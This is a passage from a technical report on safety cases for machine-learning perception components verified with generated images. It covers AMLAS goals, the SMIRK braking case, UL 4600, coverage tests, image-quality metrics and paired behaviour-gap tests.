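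Here the fog model has the generator's role and needs the same support under G5.8. Someone has to express real fog, which weather stations report as visibility in metres, on the scale of $\epsilon$, and show that it alters an image in the way the model does. If the model blends every pixel with the same grey in proportion to $\epsilon$, a photograph taken in fog may not match it at any value of $\epsilon$, because real fog hides a distant sign more than a near one and scatters the light from headlamps.

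The fog model is easier to assess than a GAN because an outsider can read its formula and compare its one setting with a visibility meter's reading. But it covers less, because the proof adds fog only to the scenes in the verification set, while a generator can supply a view from every position on the runway.

### SMIRK, an AMLAS case built on simulator images

The same question applies to tests under goal G5.6. A team that tests its network on synthetic images must show that the test platform represents the real one, and Hawkins and colleagues also leave this goal undeveloped. If the team uses one generator for both the proof and the tests, an omission in the generator weakens both, so they are not independent lines of support for the safety case.

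*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the most complete public example of a safety case that relies on synthetic images. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues claim to demonstrate sufficient evidence for its machine-learning component, and they publish the whole safety case, including all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. They relied on testing and did no formal verification.

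In SMIRK, a radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a detector network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then compares the object with the training data and blocks braking if the object differs too much from that data. This check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian.

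The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. It covers a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in daylight and clear weather, with clean sensors and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose the pedestrians based on what the simulator's object catalogue offered, not on traffic observations or accident statistics. This gave them eight figures, including one child and one road worker. Spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders represent all non-pedestrian objects.

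They divided the pedestrian figures between the data sets, so the final tests, which comprised 208,884 images, used three pedestrians the networks had never seen.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
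| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the anomaly detector meets every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. They first state that requirement as at most one miss in 99% of five-frame runs, so no more than 1% of runs may have two or more misses. They use a limit of 3% in the results, and the reported 2.3% meets only that looser limit.

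The anomaly detector removed most of the false detections but caused 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 of which involved the road worker. No road worker appeared in the development data, so the anomaly detector sometimes treated him as something other than a pedestrian. A similar monitor used to cover gaps in a generator's output would probably also reject some unfamiliar but legitimate images.

In the 25 main driving scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in all but two. In one of those two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left almost no time to slow down.

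SMIRK avoids the question in G5.6 by defining the simulator as its operational platform, so the test platform represents it perfectly. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they name some of the differences that would matter if someone did. Simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the networks saw very little besides pedestrians. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all other objects share a simplified one. The team did not systematically examine how the safety case would apply to a real car.

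A developer could apply the same solution to a generator by defining the ODD as "all conditions in which the camera's images resemble generated ones". This would make the adequacy claim true by definition, but a pilot could not tell from the weather report whether the aircraft was allowed to taxi. The proof would also no longer establish anything about a particular runway on a particular day.

### Assumption or goal

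A real vehicle needs a real ODD, so its developer must decide how to record the claim that the generative model is adequate. If the developer records it as an assumption, the safety case may contain a thousand hours of verification results under G5.7 but no evidence that any of them apply to a real camera, and a reviewer who accepts the notation has no grounds to ask for that evidence.

If the developer records the claim as a goal, the diagram stays incomplete until evidence supports it. GSN has a symbol for undeveloped elements, so readers can see that a goal lacks evidence, whereas an assumption looks complete without any. AMLAS also supports recording the claim as a goal, since G5.8 is a goal and Hawkins and colleagues require a demonstration. A team that records it as an assumption has departed from the guidance and should say so.

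An assumption can be reasonable when several companies share the work. A firm that sells a perception network to aircraft manufacturers may not know which cameras they will fit or which airports their aircraft will serve, so it can't photograph those runways. By stating an assumption, the firm honestly acknowledges what it doesn't know, and the manufacturer, as the integrator, can then supply the missing evidence. AMLAS contains an assumption of this type, A1.1, which is that the safety requirements passed down to the component are correct. The component's safety case includes no argument for it.

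But Hawkins and colleagues also say that the argument for A1.1 belongs in the safety case of the overall system, with full evidence. Likewise, if a supplier's safety case makes an assumption about a generator, it should name the organisation that will discharge the assumption, and that organisation's safety case should contain it as a goal. Otherwise the manufacturer relies on the supplier's certificate when the supplier was relying on the manufacturer to check the images.

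Naming someone can be difficult. Even for a demonstration that would run only in a simulator, Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability, and largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

Along with the assumption, the supplier also needs to hand over the generator, the latent region, the image-processing code and the distance $d$ that the proof tolerates, so that the manufacturer can measure coverage. If the manufacturer's photographs lie further than $d$ from the generated images, the supplier has to retrain the generator or repeat the proof with a larger margin. The two companies should therefore agree on $d$, and on who pays for a second proof, before the first one begins.

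In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be sufficiently independent of development, which for critical uses may mean separate teams or organisations. In the SMIRK project, engineers from one company led verification and another company led the development of the networks. For a generator, this suggests that the people who trained it should neither choose the held-out real images used to measure it nor see them beforehand.

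### The argument under G5.8, written out

The fragment below is an example for the taxiing aircraft and is not part of AMLAS. The letters $f$, $g$, $S$, $Z$, $d$, $e$ and $b$ mean the same as in the transfer argument. Each doubt would defeat the goal above it if true.

- Goal G5.8: The formal model sufficiently represents the deployed perception network and its operating environment.
  - Context: The ODD is daylight taxiing on one named runway, dry or wet. The proof covers the network $f$, the generator $g$, the states $S$ and the latent region $Z$. It tolerates a pixel distance $d$ or an output change $b$.
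  - Assumption: The equations of motion describe the aircraft correctly at one steering command per second. The manufacturer's flight-test team argues for this as a goal in the aircraft's own safety case.
  - Strategy: Argue that generated images match real ones, that the team measured the match correctly, and that the aircraft can cope if the match fails in service.
  - Goal A, coverage: In every region of $S$, at least $1 - e$ of real images lie within $d$ of an image that $g$ can produce from $Z$ for the same state.
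    - Evidence: Distances for held-out real images, with a statistical bound on $e$ for each region.
    - Doubt: The team took its photographs on a few dry days, so the sample says little about a wet runway.
    - Doubt: The photographs come from a handful of taxi runs, so thousands of nearly identical frames make the bound look tighter than it is.
  - Goal B, behaviour match: For at least $1 - e$ of real images in every region of $S$, the output of $f$ is within $b$ of its output on some image generated from $Z$ for the same state.
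    - Evidence: Behaviour gaps on held-out real images, measured with the deployed version of $f$.
    - Doubt: The team retrained $f$ after measuring the gaps.
  - Goal C, correct state: The recorded position and heading of each held-out image are accurate enough to rule out a match with the wrong state.
    - Evidence: Comparison with a second position measurement from an independent instrument.
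    - Doubt: The same surveying error affects the generator's training images and the held-out images, so the two agree with each other and both are wrong.
  - Goal D, control of the generator: The proof and the measurements use the same $g$ and $Z$, and the aircraft carries the $f$ that the proof covers.
    - Evidence: Version records for both networks and the image-processing code, and the date on which the team fixed $Z$.
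    - Doubt: Someone narrowed $Z$ after a failed proof and did not measure coverage again.
    - Doubt: The flight computer stores the weights of $f$ at lower precision.
  - Goal E, monitoring: A runtime monitor recognises conditions in which real images lack a match, early enough for the aircraft to stop safely.
    - Evidence: Detection rates on real images from outside the ODD, such as snow, and false-alarm rates on images from inside it.
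    - Doubt: The monitor learned from the same images as the generator and has the same blind spots.

Mathematically, Goals A and B are alternatives. Goals C and D support both, so a doubt about the surveyed positions is more serious than it may look in the diagram. If the positions are wrong, both the coverage figures and the behaviour gaps are wrong, and collecting more photographs with the same instrument won't correct either.

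Unlike the other goals, monitoring only limits the harm when the generator fails to represent the ODD. It doesn't show that the generator represents the ODD, so good results for Goal E shouldn't compensate for poor results for Goal A. AMLAS has a separate goal in its deployment stage, G6.4, for managing violated assumptions in service, and a developer could reasonably move the monitoring argument there and refer to it from G5.8.

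"Sufficiently" also needs a number, which must come from the safety requirement in G5.1. If the requirement allows the network to misbehave on one image in 10,000, coverage of 99.9% is too low. The team should fix $e$ before it measures anything, for the same reason that it should fix $Z$ before the final proof.

### How UL 4600 treats the same claim

UL 4600 contains no ready-made argument that a generative model is adequate. Philip Koopman, one of its principal contributors, writes in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (last updated September 2021) that the standard doesn't prescribe what a safety case looks like. Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which Mobility Engineering describes as a way to make sure developers don't miss something important.

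The current third edition (UL, 2023) covers "the effects of potentially imprecise, inaccurate, or incomplete simulation models", the effects of incomplete or biased data, and defects in engineering tools. A learned generator falls under all three, because it is a simulation model, it learns from data, and engineers use it as part of a verification tool. UL requires the developer to consider each prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, so it is not enough to write only "the generator represents the camera".

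The rule about exclusions is even more useful. A developer may exclude a difficult condition from the ODD but must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle that isn't allowed to drive in snow may still meet an unexpected snow shower, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane and that snow is rare enough where it operates for these stops to be acceptable.

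The same reasoning applies to a region of latent space. If the generator cannot produce a wet runway, the developer may restrict the ODD to dry runways, but the safety case must then explain what the aircraft does if rain starts while it is taxiing to the gate. This requirement makes it harder to obtain a proof by excluding difficult conditions.

UL 4600 also limits how long an assumption can go unexamined. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a set of introductory slides, explains that the standard uses safety performance indicators to check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether data from the field look as expected. An adequacy claim recorded as an assumption would therefore be checked eventually, but only after the vehicle had entered service, when the first sign of a mismatch might be an accident. Writing the claim as a goal moves the check earlier, while the developer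 can still retrain the generator.

The standard requires an independent assessor, but Koopman notes that the assessor may belong to the developer's own company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess the technical details. An assessor who traces each requirement to its result should notice that the SMIRK case gives two different limits for missed pedestrians. The assessor is less likely to notice that a generator never produces wet runways, unless the safety case reports coverage under each condition in a form that a non-specialist can check.

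People outside the company may see even less. According to Koopman, the developer doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or any third party, and the assessment report describes how far the case conforms to the standard without including its contents. A buyer who reads only the report therefore can't tell whether the developer argued that its generator was adequate or merely assumed it. A manufacturer that buys a certified perception network should ask for the argument under G5.8 as a condition of the contract.

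### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Other standards fit within the UL 4600 framework, and two from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) directly concern perception. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example when a camera-based detector fails in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Borg and colleagues, writing while ISO was still preparing both, observe that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements for the safety case and leave each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A developer therefore cannot show that a generator is adequate just by citing such a standard.

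As Borg and colleagues describe it, the ISO 21448 process separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. In verification, the developer shows that the system meets its requirements in the known scenarios. In validation, the developer searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely the vehicle is to encounter them. The developer adds any it finds to the known scenarios, and must modify the system if the remaining risk is too high.

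A conditional certificate provides evidence for verification. It can cover an enormous number of images, but only from conditions included in the generator's training data. Searching the latent region more thoroughly may reveal new failures of the perception network under those conditions, but it will not reveal a type of weather or road surface that the generator cannot draw. For validation, the developer needs to drive or taxi with a real camera and record every image that has no match in the generator's output. Each unmatched image is a candidate for the list of known scenarios and a reason to retrain the generator or narrow the ODD.

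## Testing whether the generator covers the operating conditions

For the coverage test, the team has to set the distance threshold and decide how to choose the real images before it counts unmatched images. The test result is the evidence for Goal A in the taxiing aircraft's safety case.

### The coverage test, step by step

1. Divide the ODD into conditions that a person could recognise from a photograph or a weather log. For the taxiing aircraft, five light levels, three surface states (dry, wet, dark with tyre rubber) and two stretches of runway give 30 conditions.
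2. Collect held-out real images in each condition, and record the aircraft's position and heading with every image.
3. For each image, search the latent region $Z$ for the closest generated image, holding the state fixed.
4. Compare the distance with $d$, the margin that the proof tolerates. An image further away than $d$ is a miss.
5. Count the misses in each condition.
6. Compute an upper confidence bound on the miss rate in each condition.

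The operating conditions should be defined in terms of the world rather than the latent region. If the latent region were divided into 30 boxes, each box would produce a set of generated images, but none of these sets would contain what the generator omits.

The search in step 3 is an optimisation problem. Katz and colleagues solved it with their verification tool, which is practical only for a small generator. Wong and Kolter suggest gradient descent, which works on larger generators but may stop at an image that isn't the closest. An imperfect search can only overstate the distance, so its only possible error is to count a match as a miss. This error is safe for a coverage claim because it understates coverage.

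One shortcut can instead overstate what the generator covers. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that searches through the latent values of a 15-layer generator quickly get stuck, so they searched over the values inside the network, after its first few layers. The later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and possibly more. The method is therefore good at demonstrating omissions, because the generator cannot reproduce a photograph that these layers cannot. But a photograph they can reproduce doesn't count as a match, because the whole generator may still be unable to reproduce it. A match found with latent values outside $Z$ doesn't count either, because the proof did not cover those values.

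The threshold in step 4 has to come from the proof. Katz and colleagues left the maximum distance open and plotted recall against it, which is enough for comparing two generators. In a safety case, an open threshold would make the test worthless, because a team could set $d$ after measuring the distances so that 99.9% of the images fall within it, and then report 99.9% coverage for any generator.

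The distance must also be measured with the same metric that the proof uses. Suppose the proof covers changes of up to 0.02 in each of 128 pixels. A real image at a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from its nearest generated image is covered if the difference is spread evenly, at about 0.018 per pixel, but not if the whole difference is in one pixel.

A generator whose images look excellent may still fail by this rule. Wong and Kolter's would fail on most corrupted photographs if the proof tolerated a difference of only 0.006 per pixel. The team then has to improve the generator or extend the proof to a larger tolerance. If it retrains the generator on the missed photographs, they are no longer held-out images, and the next test needs new ones.

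### What 3,000 images can establish

Suppose the team tests $n$ independent images and finds $k$ misses. The 95% upper bound $\bar e$ is the miss rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar e^{\,i}(1-\bar e)^{n-i}=0.05 .$$

With no misses, this reduces to $(1-\bar e)^n = 0.05$, so $\bar e$ is close to $3/n$. "Independent" means that each image comes from a separately chosen moment in operation, so successive frames from one taxi run are not independent.

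| Images | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, whole ODD | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000, whole ODD | 3 | 0.26% |
| 100, one condition | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100, one condition | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100, one condition | 3 | 7.6% |
| 3, one condition | 0 | 63% |
| None | – | 100% |

Three misses in 3,000 images give an observed miss rate of 0.1%, but the data are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.26%. If all three misses came from the same condition, the upper bound for that condition would rise to 7.6%, while the overall bound would stay at 0.26%.

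Spreading 3,000 images over 30 conditions leaves 100 for each, so even if the test finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate in each condition is about 3%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and across 30 independent bounds the chance that at least one is too low can reach 79%. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the team must raise each bound to 6.2%. Showing a bound of 0.1% in every condition, with 95% confidence in each separately, takes about 3,000 images per condition, or 90,000 in all.

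Equal samples also make the overall figure hard to interpret, because the aircraft doesn't spend equal time in each condition. If a fifth of all taxiing is on a wet runway at dusk, a 3% bound for that condition means that unmatched images from it alone could make up 0.6% of operation. The overall bound of 0.1% would hold only for images drawn at random from operation as a whole. But a random sample of 3,000 images would include only about three from a condition that makes up 0.1% of operation, and even if all three matched, the miss rate for that condition could be as high as 63%. A team will probably need a random sample for the overall figure and a separate sample from the conditions that worry it most.

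For a condition with no images, $n$ is zero and the left side of the equation equals 1 whatever the miss rate, so the data cannot rule out even a generator that fails on every such image. A random sample does limit how common an unseen condition can be, since a condition that makes up 0.1% of operation has only a 5% chance of not appearing among 3,000 images. That reasoning fails if the team took all its photographs in June, when snow had no chance of appearing. No calculation on those photographs can bound the miss rate in January. The developer has to take more photographs in January or remove snow from the ODD.

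### Why image-quality scores do not establish coverage

The coverage test is expensive, and developers of generators already publish scores that seem to answer the same question. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network called Inception and record a list of internal values, or features, for each image. They then compare the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

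$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better, and identical sets of images score zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) compares 13 driving-video generators by FID and by Fréchet Video Distance, its counterpart for whole clips. Their FID scores range from 4.0 to 52.6.

A score based on averages may barely change when a generator omits a rare condition. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 on dry runways, and a wet runway raises it by 2. If 1% of real images show a wet runway and the generator never produces one, this feature adds about 0.0008 to the score. A generator that covered every condition but shifted the feature by 3% of a standard deviation in every image would score slightly worse.

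FID also doesn't measure whether each image matches its state. A generator that swaps left and right would draw the view from 5 metres right of the centreline when the aircraft is 5 metres left of it. Over a symmetrical set of states, it would produce the same collection of images as a perfect generator and get the same score, although nearly every image would show the wrong state. There is also no formula for converting an FID of 4.0 into the probability that a real image has a match within $d$.

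Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) object in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that FID merges two faults: generated images that look wrong and real images that the generator cannot produce. Precision and recall measure these faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

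Recall differs from coverage in the transfer argument because it takes its distance threshold from the data. In the usual version, each generated image has a ball around it in feature space that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour, and a real image counts as covered if it falls inside any ball. A generated image far from all the others therefore gets a huge ball that may contain many real images. Naeem and colleagues criticise this sensitivity to outliers and put the balls around the real images instead. They call the share of these balls that contain a generated image "coverage", which also differs from coverage in the transfer argument.

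Their version has its own weakness, which is that the threshold tends to be looser for rarer conditions. Suppose a test set contains one photograph of a wet runway and thousands of dry ones. The wet photograph's nearest neighbours are all dry, so its ball extends to the dry photographs, and a generated dry runway can easily fall inside it. The metric would then count the wet runway as covered.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such pairs of metrics on simple artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Every metric failed many of the checks. These results bear most directly on coverage:

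- When the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and agreed in many others, all 12 metrics failed to respond properly. Räisä and colleagues think that the agreeing dimensions drown out the difference in most of them.
- When Räisä and colleagues removed nine of ten clusters from the generated data, either one at a time or by thinning all nine together, only two of the six diversity metrics behaved correctly both times. One of the two was the coverage metric of Naeem and colleagues.
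- All six diversity metrics failed the basic check for mode collapse, in which one broad generated cluster replaces two separate real ones.
- The size of the real data set affected every metric, in many cases even at around 10,000 data points.

The mode-collapse result matters less here, because a broad generated cluster that covers both real clusters adds extra images but omits nothing. The result for a single dimension is more worrying, because a distant pedestrian occupies very few pixels. Pixel distance has the same weakness, but the margin in the coverage test compensates for it. If adding the pedestrian changes the image by less than $d$, the proof already covers the image with the pedestrian.

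Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, rather than better than another. For example, a score of about 0.5 on one precision metric was the best attainable when the data had 64 dimensions, but it indicated poor data when there were fewer. They expect the objection that artificial data are unrealistic and reply that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. That reply is strong enough for a safety case, because the team that relies on a metric has to show that it works.

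*CADMA* (2026) describes a newer experiment with a similar result. The experimenters used data with seven clusters and gradually moved the generated samples from six of them into the seventh. Reference coverage fell from 1 to 1/7, yet recall was still high on several established metrics after most of the samples had moved. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a cluster with few generated samples left may still contain a match for a real image. A team would make a serious error if it used recall to judge how often each condition appears among its generated images.

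### What earlier generators left out

In 2019 Bau and colleagues looked directly for what generators leave out. They used a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes, such as "person" or "fence", and compared the area each class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. To see how much difference chance alone would produce, they also compared two random samples of 10,000 real images, which differed only slightly.

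A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. Bau and colleagues then took real photographs that contained people and searched for the closest image the generator's later layers could produce. Large human figures were missing rather than blurred or distorted, and the generator had filled the space with plausible background. Checking the images for visual faults would therefore not have revealed the omission.

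"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" also summarises the differences between real and generated images with the FID formula, using pixel counts per class as the features. Three successively better GANs trained on bedrooms scored 428.4, 85.2 and 22.6 (lower is better), but even the best drew too few people, doors and wardrobes. A pedestrian detector verified with such a generator could be certified largely on images of empty streets. The coverage test would expose this, because no image generated for the state "pedestrian 20 metres away" would match a real photograph of one.

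*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) introduced a way to estimate how many different images a generator produces. It relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. A sample of $s$ images contains about $s^2/2$ pairs. If the generator produces $N$ different images equally often, each pair is a duplicate with probability $1/N$, so duplicates become likely once $s$ approaches $\sqrt N$. Arora and Zhang generated a batch, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs for duplicates by eye.

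A GAN was trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. When it generated faces in batches of about 400, at least half of the batches contained a pair of near-duplicates. This suggests that it can produce roughly 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training data. Another type of GAN needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For one GAN trained on small colour photographs, batches of 50 car images were enough. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

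Arora and Zhang point out that a generator would also fail the test if it produced one image 10% of the time and otherwise chose evenly among a vast number of others. Such a generator might still cover the ODD. Passing the test would also prove little, since a generator could draw a million distinct dry runways and no wet ones. The test is an easy way to catch severe collapse, but it cannot identify what is missing.

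GANs often left out some kinds of image, a fault called mode collapse. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) traces this partly to a training objective that penalises implausible images heavily and missing ones only mildly. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that even a variant intended to prevent mode collapse can come close to its best possible training score while producing a limited number of distinct images, so a good training score is not evidence of coverage.

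### Current diffusion and video models

Most image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. They are far larger than the networks in the taxiing study, but a developer may use one to train a smaller generator for the proof. The smaller generator would probably also omit any operating conditions that the diffusion model omits.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, examined four of them: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took real photographs with captions and had each model generate an image from every caption. A second network then broke real and generated images down into 32,000 visual concepts. For each concept they computed

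$$\delta=\frac{p_{\text{generated}}}{p_{\text{real}}+p_{\text{generated}}},$$

where $p$ measures how strongly the concept is present in each set. A value of 0.5 means equal presence, and they called a concept suppressed if $\delta$ was below 0.1, which makes its weight in the generated images less than a ninth of its weight in the real ones. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while palm trees and wood textures appeared too often. None of these endangers an aircraft, but few engineers would have thought to check for them, and an airfield probably has its own equivalents.

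Newer models still have this problem. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that diffusion models and GANs both tend to under-represent the sparse parts of their training data. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that two widely used models, SDXL and FLUX-schnell, generally have difficulty giving objects unusual attributes. A team also has the fewest real photographs of rare and unusual scenes, so the statistical bound is loosest for the scenes that the generator tends to produce least well.

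The evidence for driving video is mostly individual cases. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes a model that failed to generate the oncoming vehicles at a complex intersection. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, then wrongly turned left. According to *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026), a GAN for traffic scenes failed to learn one rare, visually unusual kind of scene, and in some long clips cars slowly vanished while waiting at a red light. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents more encouraging examples, including an unexpected road user and a night drive on a snow-covered road. The developer chose these examples, and they show that the model can produce such scenes, but not how often a real snowy night would have a match among the generated scenes.

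A team that suspects an omission but cannot name it could try the method in *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026), which compares two sets of images and describes in words what one contains and the other lacks. One part of the method compares the sets concept by concept, much as Bohacek and colleagues do. Another part trains a small classifier to tell the sets apart, picks the images most typical of each, and has language models describe them.

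Flora and colleagues tested the concept-by-concept part on pairs of image sets that differed in only a small share of their images. In one pair, for example, both sets were mostly photographs of dogs, but one included a few surfboards and the other a few motorcycles. They scored its answers by how close they were in meaning to the right one, with 1 for a perfect match. It averaged 0.55, against 0.30 for an earlier method. It can miss anything outside its learned vocabulary, which may well include tyre rubber on concrete, and the classifier is there partly to catch what it misses. An average of 0.55 is high enough to justify using it to suggest a thirty-first condition for the coverage test, but if it finds no missing condition, that is not evidence that the generator covers them all.

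### Requested conditions and realised ones

Many current generators accept a description such as "rain at dusk", but the conditions a team asks for may not appear in the output. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three counts for driving simulators built on generative models. Requested coverage counts the conditions the tester asked for, realised coverage counts those that occurred in the run, and valid coverage leaves out duplicates and events caused by simulator faults. If a tester requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only cars, the run adds only to requested coverage.

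They applied the scheme to DriveArena, a simulator in which a generative model generates the camera images while a planner drives the car. They requested 360 runs, using two planners and six descriptions that ranged from cloudy weather to cyclists in fog at dawn.

| Planner | Length of run | Requested | Fully realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5 s | 90 | 84 |
| UniAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 58 |
| VAD | 5 s | 90 | 90 |
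| VAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 72 |

In total, 304 runs were fully realised and 56 only partly. In a second check on different routes, 74 of 80 runs were fully realised. The clearest failure was with the plainest description, cloudy weather, where UniAD gave no response in any of the longer runs. This was caused by a fault in the software chain, not by difficult images.

"Fully realised" means only that the run left a complete record. Cui and colleagues did not independently check whether the images matched the tester's requests, so some of the 304 runs may have shown a dry road when the tester asked for a wet one. A developer can check this by having people label a random sample of the generated images without knowing what was requested. If 100 independent requests for a wet runway all produce one, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is again 3%.

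In another test by Cui and colleagues, 690 of 1,219 apparently dangerous events from a traffic simulator were artefacts, such as an emergency stop at a break in the road map. When they selected 100 events purely to cover as many conditions as possible, 58 were artefacts or otherwise invalid and only 17 were genuine failures of the driving system. Deciding which events are valid takes judgement. In an audit of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases, mostly because of disputes over what counts as a duplicate, but the audit confirmed the artefact labels.

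Cui and colleagues would let a team stop testing when new runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, provided that every requested condition has been filled. This rule can save a lot of computing time, but it covers only requested conditions. A team that never requests snow can meet the rule without a single snowy run, so the list of conditions should come from weather records and recordings of real operation, not from the descriptions that the generator accepts.

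## Testing whether the network behaves the same on generated and real images

The coverage test can count an image as a miss because of a difference that does not affect the perception network. Goal B in the taxiing aircraft's safety case avoids this by relying instead on the behaviour gap, which is the difference between how the network behaves on real and generated images. The team measures the gap on matched real and generated images, and can also compare whole runs of the vehicle.

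### The paired test

For the taxiing aircraft, the test could work as follows.

1. Fix the versions of the perception network $f$ and the generator $g$, the latent region $Z$ and the rule for matching images.
2. Let the network steer a real aircraft, with a pilot ready to take over. Record each camera image together with an independent measurement of position and heading.
3. For each real image, generate a partner for the same state, using latent values from $Z$.
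4. Run $f$ on both images and record the behaviour gap in the steering angle.
5. Keep the largest gap from each run, and look at the images behind the worst ones.

In step 2, a behaviour test should use runs in which the network steers using the images. A human pilot keeps the aircraft near the centreline, while a faulty network may steer it to places the pilot never would. Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on frames from simulated runs in which the controller acted on the car's true state. A controller that acts on camera images makes different errors and may reach different states.

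*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) suggests collecting matched states and images in a controlled test facility, where extra positioning sensors or human annotators supply the state. Reconstructed scenes can provide closer pairs. Software fits a three-dimensional model to a recorded drive and renders it from the recorded camera positions, so each real frame has a rendered counterpart showing the same objects. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the remaining gap is then largely in appearance, which developers can partly measure against the recording. But if they render the scene as though the car had driven a metre further to the left, they have no recorded frame to compare it with.

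The choice of matching rule is not very critical because a poor rule, like a poor search in the coverage test, can only make the gap look too large. The team could choose the partner with the closest pixels, or the one generated for the light and surface that the pilot noted. It could also do without partners, because the verification tool has already computed a range of steering angles for each cell of the state space. The gap is then the amount by which the steering angle for the real image falls outside that range. This method is valid, but the team learns little about the generator from it if the ranges are wide.

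The test pairs also have to be new, especially for a generator like that of Geng and colleagues, which is trained directly to reduce the behaviour gap. Akinwande and colleagues fit their generator to images alone and never tune it to the controller, so a small gap would be more persuasive in their case.

Comparing average accuracy on the two sets of images is not enough, because the network can score the same on both while making different mistakes. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in real images and 950 of 1,000 in their generated partners. It may have missed the same 50 pedestrians both times, or it may have missed 50 in the real images and 50 others in the generated ones. In the second case, testing on the generated images would have revealed none of the detector's failures on the real ones.

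Paired tests are not worth the effort when a proof shows that the detector finds the pedestrian in every generated image. Each disagreement is then a pedestrian missed in a real image, and the team could have counted those misses without generating anything. Pairs are more useful when the proof covers something that tests on single images cannot, such as the consequences of each steering command through a whole run.

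### From measured gaps to a bound

Conformal prediction turns the measured gaps into a bound that a new gap will probably not exceed, and it makes no assumption about how the gaps are distributed. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, set out the method. Sort the $n$ measured gaps $\delta$ in increasing order, choose an acceptable failure probability $a$, and take the gap with rank $r$ as the bound $b$:

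$$b=\delta_{(r)},\qquad r=\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil ,\qquad \Pr[\delta_{\text{new}}\le b]\ \ge\ 1-a .$$

The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. Suppose 19 taxi runs have these largest gaps, in degrees of steering:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 3.2

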